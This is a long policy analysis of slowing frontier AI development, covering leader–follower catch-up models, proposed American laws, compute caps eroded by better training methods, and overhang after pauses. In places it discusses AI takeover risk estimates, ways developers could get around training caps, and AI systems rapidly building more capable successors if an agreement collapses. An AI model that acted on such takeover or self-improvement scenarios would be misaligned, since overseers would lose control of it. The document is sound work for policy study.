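The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months, but needs another six for the rest. If it had kept its original speed, it would have drawn level after six. In general, a follower whose own research runs at a constant speed closes a gap of G in

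T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

The more a follower depends on diffusion, the more its catch-up time exceeds the original gap. If it copies nothing, the two are equal.

In Gan's full model, research also speeds up as compute grows and as better AI helps with the work. The model covers the takeoff, meaning here the period between AI that can automate coding and AI that surpasses the top human experts in every field. In the main calibration, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion and takes 12 months to catch up with a halted leader.

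Gan took the six-month gap, the 12-month catch-up time and an 18-month takeoff at full speed from AI Futures Project, which offered them as judgments. Gan also assumed that compute doubles every six months and that a company must quadruple its research compute to double its speed. These numbers are therefore not independent evidence about China. The 81% is what diffusion would have to contribute for the other numbers to be right. In the simpler version with constant speeds and the same 12-month catch-up time, a four-month gap would imply 94% and an eight-month gap 58%.

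The Institute for Progress' compute ratio allows a rough check of Gan's calibration, in which the follower does as much research of its own as 1.7%, or about one-sixtieth, of the leader's compute would allow. The institute's ratio gives China one-sixteenth of America's compute. If China uses it equally well, its own research should run at a quarter of the American speed, about twice as fast as Gan assumes. In Gan's closest case, a follower at 27% of the leader's speed catches up in 9.1 months. With the institute's ratio, the model therefore gives a catch-up time of a little over nine months instead of 12, which is still longer than the gap.

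A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it still moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the example above, if the leader slowed from five units a month to two, its lead would shrink towards 7.5 units but never disappear. Its safety margin would shrink too, because the follower could then catch up in about five months if the leader stopped. A leader slower than the follower's own research is eventually overtaken unless it finishes first. If the leader in the example slowed to half a unit a month, below the follower's own one unit, it would lose its lead after about 16 months.

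In the full calibration, the leader needs to put only 0.85% of its compute into capabilities research to keep its lead through the whole takeoff, compared with 50% at full speed. If it puts in 0.5%, and another 25% into safety research, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The minimum is low because Gan's follower can do so little alone. With the institute's 16-fold ratio, the same formula gives a minimum of about 3%.

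An American halt could delay the most advanced systems by much more than the time China would need to match today's. By Gan's equations, if the leader halted at the start of the takeoff and never resumed, the follower would draw level after 12 months. It would then have no one to copy and would finish the takeoff only in month 48, which is 30 months after the leader would have finished at full speed. With the 16-fold ratio, the delay would be about 20 months. Both figures are illustrations. The United States would probably resume once China drew level, however, so the net delay also depends on how an American law uses the lead.

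### Four options for an American law

The AI Futures Project proposes four options. It would start with the simplest and use either the compute shares or the age rule, but not both.

The simplest option is a temporary halt during which all compute goes to outside customers. Companies could still prepare by generating training data before the halt began, and their engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models. The group sees this as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

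The next option is to require companies to reserve minimum shares of their compute, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research. They could get around these minimums by having customers produce training data for them, so they would have to promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. They could also pass off capabilities research as safety research. The group would therefore make them publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%, so that rivals would also benefit from any capabilities work hidden there. The group would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the arrangement worked.

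The age rule would allow companies to use models for AI research only if the models had finished training at least nine months earlier. The more AI contributes to research, the more the rule would slow progress. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as research. A reader commenting on the proposals at AI Futures Project objected that it is hard to say when training ends, since companies keep adjusting their models. The reader also feared that capabilities would build up during the wait without real-world feedback on alignment.

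The last option is to limit risk directly. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate how likely each company was to cause a catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum. In the group's example, the probability of an irreversible AI takeover is 75% if companies go at full speed and 40% under this regime. With three frontier companies, that means allowing an average risk of roughly 1% a month. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. The group considers this the best option if the government runs it well, but also the one most exposed to incompetence and political abuse, because it relies so heavily on the assessors' judgment.

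Gan's equations give rough estimates of the delays, again assuming that a full-speed takeoff takes 18 months. A leader that halts for 12 months at the start and then resumes at full speed finishes in month 23. The net delay is only about five months because the leader's compute grows during the halt, so it progresses faster afterwards. A leader that instead devotes a constant 5% of its compute to capabilities finishes in month 33, a net delay of about 15 months, and stays ahead of the follower throughout. The AI Futures Project thinks published safety research might advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. If so, the leader finishes in month 28, a delay of ten months.

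A steady slowdown can therefore gain more time than a halt, even though the leader keeps its lead in both cases. But the slowdown cuts the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to as little as 4.5, which leaves the government less time to react if the follower speeds up.

Gan also calculated how such rules would change the probability of a catastrophe if the follower kept racing. The calculation starts from the AI Futures Project's figure of a 75% chance of catastrophe for a single country at full speed, so the absolute numbers mean little, but the comparison between the rules is informative. The result depends heavily on whether the first country to finish the takeoff can end the danger from the other country's AI.

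| Rule in the leading country | If the first to finish ends the danger | If the danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month halt, all compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| 12-month halt, freed compute to safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% capabilities, 25% safety, the rest to customers | 41% | 86% |
| Age rule for research models | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly risk limit | 97% | 99% |

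If the first country to finish ends the danger, the age rule and the risk limit make a catastrophe more likely than having no rule. They slow the leader mainly in the late, dangerous part of the takeoff, which gives the follower time to catch up using AI that is just as powerful but less safe. With no foreign rival, they would lower the leader's risk from 75% to 68% and 65%, respectively. The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late because smarter AI makes each extra month more useful for safety research. This only partly conflicts with Gan's result, because Gan keeps the rule fixed, while the group would relax the risk limit if China accelerated.

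The right-hand column is discouraging for any purely American law. If each country's AI stays dangerous until that country completes its own takeoff, the probability is still 86% under the best rule in the table, mostly because the follower neither slows down nor does more safety research.

### Whether a law would come in time

The AI Futures Project says that the US government could require companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. A reader replied that no existing statute mentions compute shares or training runs. The president could try using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that it does not authorise peacetime tariffs. The Defense Production Act is another candidate, but it exists to make factories produce more, so using it to make data centres do less would invite a similar defeat in court.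 The reader estimated that a new statute, a new agency and its detailed rules would take four to six years. The group's forecasters give median estimates ranging from 2027 to 2030 for when AI will fully automate coding.

Congress passed emergency laws within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. It could do so again after a serious AI accident, especially if someone had already drafted the bill. The law would also have to give auditors a legal right of entry, like the one bank examiners have. METR could work inside Anthropic because the company agreed to it, and a company can withdraw its agreement when an audit threatens to stop a training run.

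### Whether China would take the lead

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would win. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, who put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Amodei is more open to slowing down, but he also argues that if democracies slow by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

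The AI Futures Project replies that China also has reasons to want safe AI and might follow the American example. If China did not, the United States could speed up again before losing its lead. The group also doubts that racing would preserve the lead, because American companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by foreign governments. If a company raced to superhuman AI and China stole it, the lead would disappear when it mattered most. A slower company that used the time to improve its security might be further ahead at that point.

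The United States could also lengthen its lead by restricting China's access to chips and to American models. Gan simulated both restrictions, starting from the 12-month catch-up time. Slowing the follower's own research by 25%, as export controls on chips might do, raised the catch-up time to 13.5 months. Halving diffusion from the leader to the follower raised it to 14.9 months. If the American companies then extended their halt to match and used the time for safety research, the probability of a catastrophe fell from 29% to 24% in the first case and 18% in the second, assuming that the first country to finish ends the danger.

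Recent evidence suggests that such measures have some effect. After the United States tightened its rules on chip rental, the Chinese company Zhipu reportedly postponed planned releases. Anthropic says that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, at a possible cost of 5–7% of its revenue, but it expects attackers to find ways round them. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. American companies can hide a model's reasoning, but customers who use the model to write software still see the code it writes and the actions it takes. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that once one Chinese developer has learned from an American model, others can learn from the Chinese one.

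Blocking diffusion also has a drawback for a country that plans to slow down. A follower that copies less falls further behind, but its progress then depends less on the leader's, so a later American slowdown would slow it less. Hindustan Times warns that American companies may regret closing off access, since Chinese researchers already doubt that they should rely on distillation.

Some supporters of export controls want the United States to extend its lead before it slows down. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argues that tighter controls on chips and distillation could secure "a commanding lead by 2028". When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). Qian expects fear of China to persist however large the measured lead, which would make "get ahead first" a permanent argument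 against regulation. Congress could avoid this by specifying in law how small the lead must become before American companies may speed up again. It would have to choose that threshold while estimates of the current lead range from about four to nine months.

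## How more efficient training weakens a fixed compute cap

A treaty between the United States and China would bind both the leader and its nearest follower. But training methods would keep improving, so if the treaty set a fixed limit in FLOP, developers could eventually build a dangerous model without exceeding it.

Suppose that such a model needs R FLOP today, that the treaty caps each training run at C FLOP, and that better methods divide the necessary compute by a every year. After t years the model needs only R/aᵗ FLOP. The cap stops working once that figure has fallen to C, after

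t = ln(R/C) / ln(a) years.

If the model needs ten times as much compute as the cap allows and training methods become three times as efficient each year, the cap lasts about 25 months. If they become sixty times as efficient each year, it lasts about seven. Each tenfold cut in the cap adds only another 25 months in the first case and seven in the second.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Model needs 2 times the cap | Model needs 10 times the cap | Model needs 100 times the cap |
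|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 18 months | 59 months | 118 months |
| 3-fold | 8 months | 25 months | 50 months |
| 10-fold | 4 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 7 months | 13 months |

Negotiators would not know which column applied, because nobody can measure R for a model that does not exist yet. If they believed they had a tenfold margin but really had a twofold one, a cap they expected to last 25 months would fail after eight.

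Methods also improve in jumps. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an estimate that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, brought a roughly tenfold gain in efficiency on some mathematics and science tests. If a cap were set at a tenth of the compute a capability requires, another gain of that size would immediately bring that capability within the cap.

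### From the life of a cap to net delay

The net delay equals the life of a cap only if developers could have trained the dangerous model on the day the cap took effect. Otherwise, we have to subtract the time they would have needed without the cap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year.

Suppose that a dangerous model would need ten times the compute of today's largest training run with today's methods, and that a treaty caps runs at today's size. Without the treaty, compute grows fivefold a year and methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the model arrives after ten months. With the treaty, only methods improve, and the model arrives after 25 months, a delay of 15 months. If methods instead become 60 times as efficient each year, the model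 arrives after about five months without the treaty and seven with it, a delay of only two months. Capping runs at one-tenth of today's largest would raise these delays to 40 months and nine months.

### What the published rates measure

The range of 3 to 60 times a year comes from Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026). Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI.

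The low end comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the pretraining compute a model needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an improvement of about 2.7 times a year, which most writers round to three.

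The high estimates come from Scher (2025), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which used an index averaging ten benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). For each of about a dozen scores on that index, Scher measured how fast the least training compute any model had used to reach it fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year and the weighted average was 57-fold.

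Qwen3-30B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. A cap at that lower level of compute would have kept developers from matching Qwen2.5-72B for at most seven and a half months.

Scher's results for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, which led one critic to call the method unreliable. The critic also suspected that two unusually expensive models had inflated the average. Scher removed them and got an average of 44-fold, with the same median, and the critic withdrew that objection. After weighing the other literature, Scher guesses 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

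The two ends of the range differ so much partly because Scher measured catch-up, meaning how quickly developers can use little compute to reproduce what a model trained with much more compute has already done. Distillation is one way to do this. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher model's abilities with 3% of the compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

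If a treaty takes effect before anyone has trained the dangerous model, developers have no such model to use as a teacher, and the sixtyfold rate is probably much too fast. If the model already exists and the cap is only meant to stop others from reproducing it, the catch-up rate is the right one. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found a similar contrast. Over the period it covered, the compute needed for modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. At the frontier, methods common to the whole industry improved efficiency only 7.5-fold, while training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. The slower frontier rate matters more for net delay, which concerns when a capability first appears.

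The studies also use different measures of capability. Some measure only how well a model predicts text, while others use benchmarks, which developers increasingly train their models for. Recent models also often use more compute on each answer, so part of the apparent saving in training is compute that has moved to inference. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measured the cost of inference and found that better algorithms cut it about threefold a year. This matches the figure for pretraining, but the match is weak support for either figure because they measure different things.

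Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with compute when methods stay the same, and attributed the rest of the industry's progress to better methods. Their central estimate is that training efficiency rises sixfold a year, but the factor could be from 1 to 50 because the estimate depends on only 12 Llama models. The oldest two generations imply factors of four to five, and the newest implies 20.

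Their results also suggest that under a freeze on training compute, a year's worth of progress would take about 22 months. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 points a year on their scale, and improved methods alone would have raised it by about 0.3.

Even these figures may be too high for a world with a cap, since some methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Around 2017, researchers began replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which today's language models use. According to Epoch AI, experiments showed that the change made training 6.3 times more efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which reports these experiments, estimates that all improvements over a decade multiplied efficiency by about 3,360 for models of the size common in 2023, but perhaps by only 20 for tiny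 ones. The larger estimate is highly uncertain because it extrapolates from experiments that used less than one ten-thousandth of the compute to which it applies.

If this is right, much of the apparent improvement in methods comes from using the same methods in ever larger runs, and a cap would end that gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which new methods help only while there is enough compute to exploit them, so capability stagnates under a fixed cap. But it adds that researchers facing a long-term limit might look for methods that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates an improvement of only 1.6 times a year when model size and the amount of data stay fixed. At that rate, a tenfold margin would last almost five years.

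Epoch AI's best guess is that training efficiency rises tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times, when all improvements are counted, including better data and the later stages of training. If a cap left a tenfold margin, efficiency gains would use it up in a year at the central rate, 40 months at the low end of the interval and seven months at the high end.

### Whether a cap would slow research

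So far we have assumed that methods improve as fast under a cap as without one. But researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better methods. A cap on an organisation's total compute could therefore slow them down, whereas a cap on each training run does not restrict experiments.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested how tight such a cap would have to be. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated the total FLOP used in the original research's experiments and the speed of the hardware. He then calculated how many of the innovations would have fitted under various limits.

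About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2. About half would also have been possible on eight H100s, Nvidia chips that AI companies buy by the tens of thousands. The inventors of the transformer used a single machine with about 1% of the computing power of those eight chips. Nine of the innovations needed almost no computation because they only rearranged existing arithmetic to run faster, though some of these had to be tested on a lot of hardware at once.

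But the experiments are getting larger. Excluding those nine, the FLOP used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will need 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels might then slow research, but they would be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported, so he missed failed attempts and later work that showed whether a method held up in large models. He also left out everything that closed companies keep secret and all the later stages of training. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would waste less of it. The study also gives every innovation the same weight. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that the transformer alone brought 72% of the gains on a logarithmic scale, so the half of innovations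 that fits under a cap could contain most of the progress.

A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* raises a deeper objection to this kind of reconstruction. Researchers find clever ideas by trial and error and tell a neater story afterwards, the commenter argues, so most of these ideas would never have appeared if compute had stayed expensive. In that case, the cost of the successful experiment is a poor guide to the cost of the search.

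Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, come closer to this second view. They forecast the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs for it, that a model completes half the time. In their model the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, A. Efficiency improves at the rate

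dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here E is the compute available for experiments, λ measures how strongly extra compute speeds up research, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. In the long run, efficiency can grow only at a rate proportional to E's growth rate. If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

The researchers combined this model with data on OpenAI's compute from 2018 to 2025 and the company's spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. They forecast that AI will be able to do month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend would suggest. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. These delays come only from slower growth in compute, so a cap that stopped the growth would cause longer delays.

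The evidence for the model is limited. In two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the time horizon rose with compute roughly as predicted, but with signs of diminishing returns. If returns are diminishing, the delays would be longer, with week-long tasks arriving seven years late instead of two. The forecast dates may also be too late, because they assume that the time horizon doubles every seven months, and Ho and colleagues cite signs that the doubling time fell to about four months in 2024. The larger weakness is that the model treats compute as the only input to research. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers, halving the growth of compute slowed the time horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%, but they did not model AI systems doing the research.

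Their equation also gives a different life for a cap if a treaty freezes all the compute that developers use for research. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and no extra compute makes up for it. The cap then lasts

t = ((R/C)^β − 1) / (β × ln(a)) years,

where a is the yearly improvement at the start of the freeze. With β close to zero this is the original formula. An estimate that the researchers cite puts λ/β at about 0.95, so β lies between roughly 0.5 and 1 if λ does. With a tenfold margin and threefold progress at the start, the cap would last almost four years at β = 0.5 and about eight years at β = 1, compared with 25 months in the original formula. With sixtyfold progress it would last 13 or 26 months instead of seven.

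A treaty might also cut the compute for research without freezing it for good. If the speed of research varies with the square root of compute, as some forecasters assume, a fivefold cut makes research about two times slower. Any slowdown s multiplies the life of the cap:

t = s × ln(R/C) / ln(a) years.

With a tenfold margin, a cut in compute that halves the speed of research would make the cap last 50 months instead of 25 if training efficiency improves threefold a year, and 13 months instead of seven if it improves sixtyfold. If AI did all the research, the same cut could slow it about 3.5-fold, because it would reduce both the number of AIs doing research and the experiments they could run. The cap would then last about seven years at the threefold rate and two years at the sixtyfold rate. But AIs would presumably work much faster than people to begin with, which could cancel the added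 delay.

Barnett's findings and those of Whitfill and colleagues are compatible, because researchers could discover many useful methods with very little compute and still discover them more slowly than before. A treaty that caps total research compute could therefore plausibly last two or more times as long as the simple formula suggests, but one that limits only the size of each run has no such advantage.

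### Ways around a limit on training runs

A limit on training runs also becomes less effective if developers can get the same result without one large run in one large data centre.

In distributed training, many small clusters train the same model and exchange results over a network. This lets a developer spread a run over sites that are each too small for inspectors to watch. The run is still illegal if it exceeds the cap, and distributing it does not reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering the size at which monitoring starts. Both measures would bring more ordinary users under supervision.

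Developers can also get more out of a model without breaking the cap by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so limits on inference would have to cover far more places. If dangerous results require a very large amount of inference, developers may still need big clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. Developers can also run one model to produce training data for the next, and a cap that counts only the final training run excludes the compute used to produce that data.

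AI-run research could shorten the life of a cap the most. A company that stays below the cap could still run thousands of copies of an existing model to search for better methods. How much this would speed up research with a fixed number of chips is in dispute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the question with a standard formula from economics, in which a number ρ describes how easily one input can replace another. If ρ is below zero, a fixed supply of compute limits what any number of researchers can achieve. When both inputs have equal weight, the maximum speed-up is

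2^(1/|ρ|).

A study of American manufacturing implies a value of about −0.4, which would let research go at most six times faster. Forethought thinks a value between −0.2 and 0 is more likely for AI, which would raise that limit to at least 32 times. It argues that AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous, and that more efficient models need less compute per experiment, so the same chips can run more experiments. Sceptics reply that only experiments close to the size of frontier models are informative. Forethought answers that such experiments have become scarcer for ten years, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips, yet progress did not slow down.

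If people make training three times as efficient each year, a cap with a tenfold margin would last a little over four months if that progress sped up sixfold, and less than a month if it sped up 32-fold. These figures ignore the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance that efficiency would rise at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Epoch AI puts the chance at about 15%, because it suspects that much past progress depended on larger training runs. A 100,000-fold rise in a year would use up even a hundredfold margin within five months.

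### Lowering the cap over time

Regulators could respond by reducing the cap as methods improve. If they divide it by c every year, it lasts

t = ln(R/C) / (ln(a) − ln(c)) years,

and if c is at least as large as a, it never fails for this reason. With a tenfold margin and threefold progress, a cap that regulators halve each year lasts 68 months, while a fixed one lasts 25.

However, the regulators would have to know how fast methods were improving, and companies keep many of their methods secret. If a treaty divided the cap by three every year but methods improved tenfold a year, a tenfold margin would still last 23 months, almost twice as long as under a fixed cap. A treaty could instead lower the cap whenever the best models trained just below it scored higher on tests. But companies might then hide what their models can do, and states would have to agree on the tests.

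A falling cap also covers more and more ordinary computing. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP that falls threefold a year reaches 10²² after a little over six years. A single H100 at full speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so it could complete a run of that size in less than four months. If the cap had to fall sixtyfold a year, it would reach 10²² in 20 months. With a cap that low, the authorities would need to track individual chips in universities, hospitals and small companies.

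*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the same calculation in chips. If training efficiency triples each year, a model that required 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have required only about 1,000 in 2024. Inspectors must therefore cover a growing share of the world's hardware, or most of it from the start. Barnett thinks limits on compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

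Lowering the cap also cannot undo what developers have already trained legally. A state that waits for clear evidence of danger may find that the old cap already allowed the dangerous model, and according to Barnett, verifying that every copy of a model is gone is an unsolved problem. Starting with a strict cap is therefore safer than relying on later cuts, but it imposes a greater burden from the first day and is harder to negotiate.

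### Limits on research

Repeatedly lowering the cap eventually becomes impractical, so Barnett wants to slow improvements in training methods. In *The Closing Window*, he says governments would probably need some restrictions on AI research to hold back AI "for more than a few months".

The formula supports this claim only if the margin is small or progress is very fast. With a tenfold margin, a fixed cap lasts one year at Epoch AI's best guess for the rate of progress and two years at the older threefold rate. The fastest estimate Barnett relies on is Scher's, which measures catch-up. But the claim is much stronger if governments want a delay of many years, or if AI takes over research. At tenfold progress a year, even a hundredfold margin disappears in two years.

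Limits on research would be valuable because they would make any compute cap last longer. With a tenfold margin, halving the speed of research gains as much time as making the cap ten times stricter, without taking chips from anyone who only wants to run existing models. Research is also hard to reverse because governments cannot make people forget a method, whereas they can collect chips after the fact, though at great cost.

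Barnett would restrict work that raises general capabilities or makes distributed training easier, and leave as much other research alone as possible. He thinks few enough people can advance the frontier that authorities could still track them and interview them about their work. He admits the restrictions would be hard to enforce and verify, especially if researchers moved to uncooperative countries or states ran secret programmes.

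His own study of the 36 innovations suggests that the restrictions would have to reach well beyond the frontier companies. If researchers can make half of these discoveries on eight chips, a ban on only the largest developers would leave out thousands of university groups and small firms. Including them would mean separating forbidden from permitted work in many fields, because better training methods help biologists and climate scientists as well as AI companies. Safety research would also be as hard to tell from capabilities research as it is under Anthropic's 14-day rule.

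By slowing research, the restrictions would also keep useful AI expensive for the public for longer and delay any gains to medicine or science from stronger models. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year, partly because of better algorithms. Barnett accepts that limits would delay the benefits of AI along with the risks, but thinks it is probably worth giving up some speed. Someone who expects large benefits soon, or who doubts that the models are dangerous, could reasonably disagree.

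Nuclear weapons offer a partial precedent for keeping AI training methods secret. The US Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret even if a private person works it out independently. In 1979 the government used the act to obtain a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after others published similar information. AI secrets would be harder to keep because researchers have published openly for decades and many of their methods fit into a few lines of code.

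A government that did not want to police ideas could restrict the compute for experiments instead. By the square-root rule, a fivefold cut would halve the pace of efficiency gains and double the life of a cap. To halve the pace again, the government would have to cut experimental compute to one twenty-fifth of its original level.

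## How quickly progress catches up when a pause ends

Even if a pause or cap holds until it expires, most of the delay can disappear within months if developers have acquired more chips and better methods in the meantime. How much delay remains depends on what they could accumulate while the restrictions were in force and how quickly they are allowed to use it afterward.

### What developers can store up

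AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) defines an overhang as the extent to which leading companies could quickly raise their models' capabilities if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. The usual measure is training compute, counted in factors of ten. If a cap limits training runs to 10²⁶ FLOP and a company already owns enough chips for a 10²⁸ FLOP run, the overhang is two factors of ten.

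During a pause, the supply of chips grows as long as factories keep selling them to anyone, including companies that only run existing models. Inspectors can count chips, and chips eventually wear out, after about five years by one estimate in the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. New methods also accumulate if researchers keep experimenting on small models, and a company can use a known method in its next training run.

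Money and talent are harder to keep in reserve during a long pause, because investors and researchers tend to leave. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023), also by AI Impacts, suggests that investors might return soon after a ban ended, but that companies would need longer to win back researchers who had changed careers.

According to AI Impacts, stored progress turns into rapid progress only if the restriction ends suddenly or developers suddenly evade it. Progress must also be able to return to roughly where it would have been without the restriction. Companies' idle chips make no difference while a cap stays in force and nobody can evade it. If progress resumes at its old rate after a 12-month pause, every later capability arrives 12 months late. The author expects partial catch-up but does not know how much.

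A restriction can end suddenly if it expires without being extended, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it after a rival's breakthrough. A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, who describes the modelling behind *AI 2040*, estimates about a 50% chance that the agreement in that scenario would dissolve or badly weaken before 2040.

### A 12-month pause, with and without stored progress

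Suppose again that the compute available for training grows fivefold a year and methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute, the product of the two, grows 15-fold. Suppose also that all frontier training stops for 12 months, and that a particular capability would otherwise have appeared on the day the pause ends.

If chips and methods both keep improving during the pause, developers finish it with 15 times the effective compute they had at the start, as much as they would have had without the pause. They lack only a trained model, so if training takes two months, the capability arrives about two months late.

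If the agreement also freezes hardware, effective compute has risen only threefold, and developers still need another factor of five. At the old rate of growth they make it up in

ln(5) / ln(15) = 0.59 years,

or about seven months. The training run adds nothing to this, because it would have taken just as long without the pause. If the agreement freezes methods as well, developers continue from where they stopped, and the capability arrives 12 months late.

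| What keeps improving during the pause | Effective compute at the end | Factor still missing | Net delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods | 15 times | None | About 2 months |
| Chips only | 5 times | 3 | About 5 months |
| Methods only | 3 times | 5 | About 7 months |
| Neither | Unchanged | 15 | 12 months |

The delay depends on when developers would have reached a capability without the pause. A capability due three months into the pause arrives at least nine months late, even if chips and methods keep improving. A capability due a year after the pause ends arrives on time if chips and methods kept improving, but seven months late after a hardware freeze. Critics who call a pause useless because of the overhang are usually thinking of the later capabilities.

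The delays depend more on the balance between hardware and methods than on their combined speed. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, not 15-fold. If both inputs improve more slowly in the same proportion, the delays remain five and seven months. But if methods improve tenfold a year and hardware still improves fivefold, freezing hardware delays progress by five months and freezing methods delays it by seven, the reverse of the original result.

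The example also assumes that everything researchers learn from small experiments works at full scale on the first attempt. AI Impacts doubts this, since a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the company had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. A pause also makes the real delay longer than in the table by interrupting the release of new models, which help with research, bring in revenue, attract staff and produce data for their successors. However, the delay is shortened because a company whose stock of chips is frozen can still give training a larger share of them when the pause ends, and because AI may by then do much of the research, so methods improve faster than before.

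### Pauses in other technologies

AI Impacts looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event interrupted a steady trend and progress then quickly returned to its old path. It found no good example.

The land speed record came closest to catching up after a pause. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and the record rose very quickly for two years. It still fell short of the pre-war trend, and then progress stopped again.

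A commenter on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* proposed warships as a better example of overhang. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the great powers' fleets until the treaty system lapsed in 1936, but aircraft kept improving. Counting a small escort carrier as 30% of a full-sized one, the commenter calculated that the US Navy had the equivalent of about seven carriers at the start of World War II and 61 in 1945. Another commenter replied that the war explains this growth, since the navy would never have built so many carriers in peacetime. The post's author had looked at figures for total naval tonnage and found them too unreliable to settle the matter.

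The lack of examples is some evidence against full catch-up, but it is weaker than it looks. The author suggests it may be because temporary bans tend to become permanent or give way to lasting regulation. That makes a sudden end less likely, but it does not help if an agreement between rival states collapses. AI may also depend unusually heavily on a single input. A reader at AI Impacts pointed out that most technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause.

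### Stopping software while compute grows

*AI 2040* describes an agreement between the United States and China that holds back software improvements from about 2030 but lets compute grow. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that this would make a later collapse of the agreement much more dangerous. He fears that AI systems could then do the research and rapidly build more capable successors.

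Using growth rates from the scenario, Davidson calculates that total compute would rise about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. He credits the AI Futures Project with the estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes such a surge about five times faster. The surge would therefore be 25 times faster by 2033 (5²) and 625 times faster by 2040 (5⁴), which he rounds to 600. A surge that would take a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The other side would have very little time to react, which is why the scenario relies on each country's ability to destroy the other's data centres.

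Unused algorithms would accumulate too. Companies in the scenario must publish their new algorithms, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could use all the forbidden ones at once. Davidson adds that more and more countries and companies would own enough compute to start their own surge.

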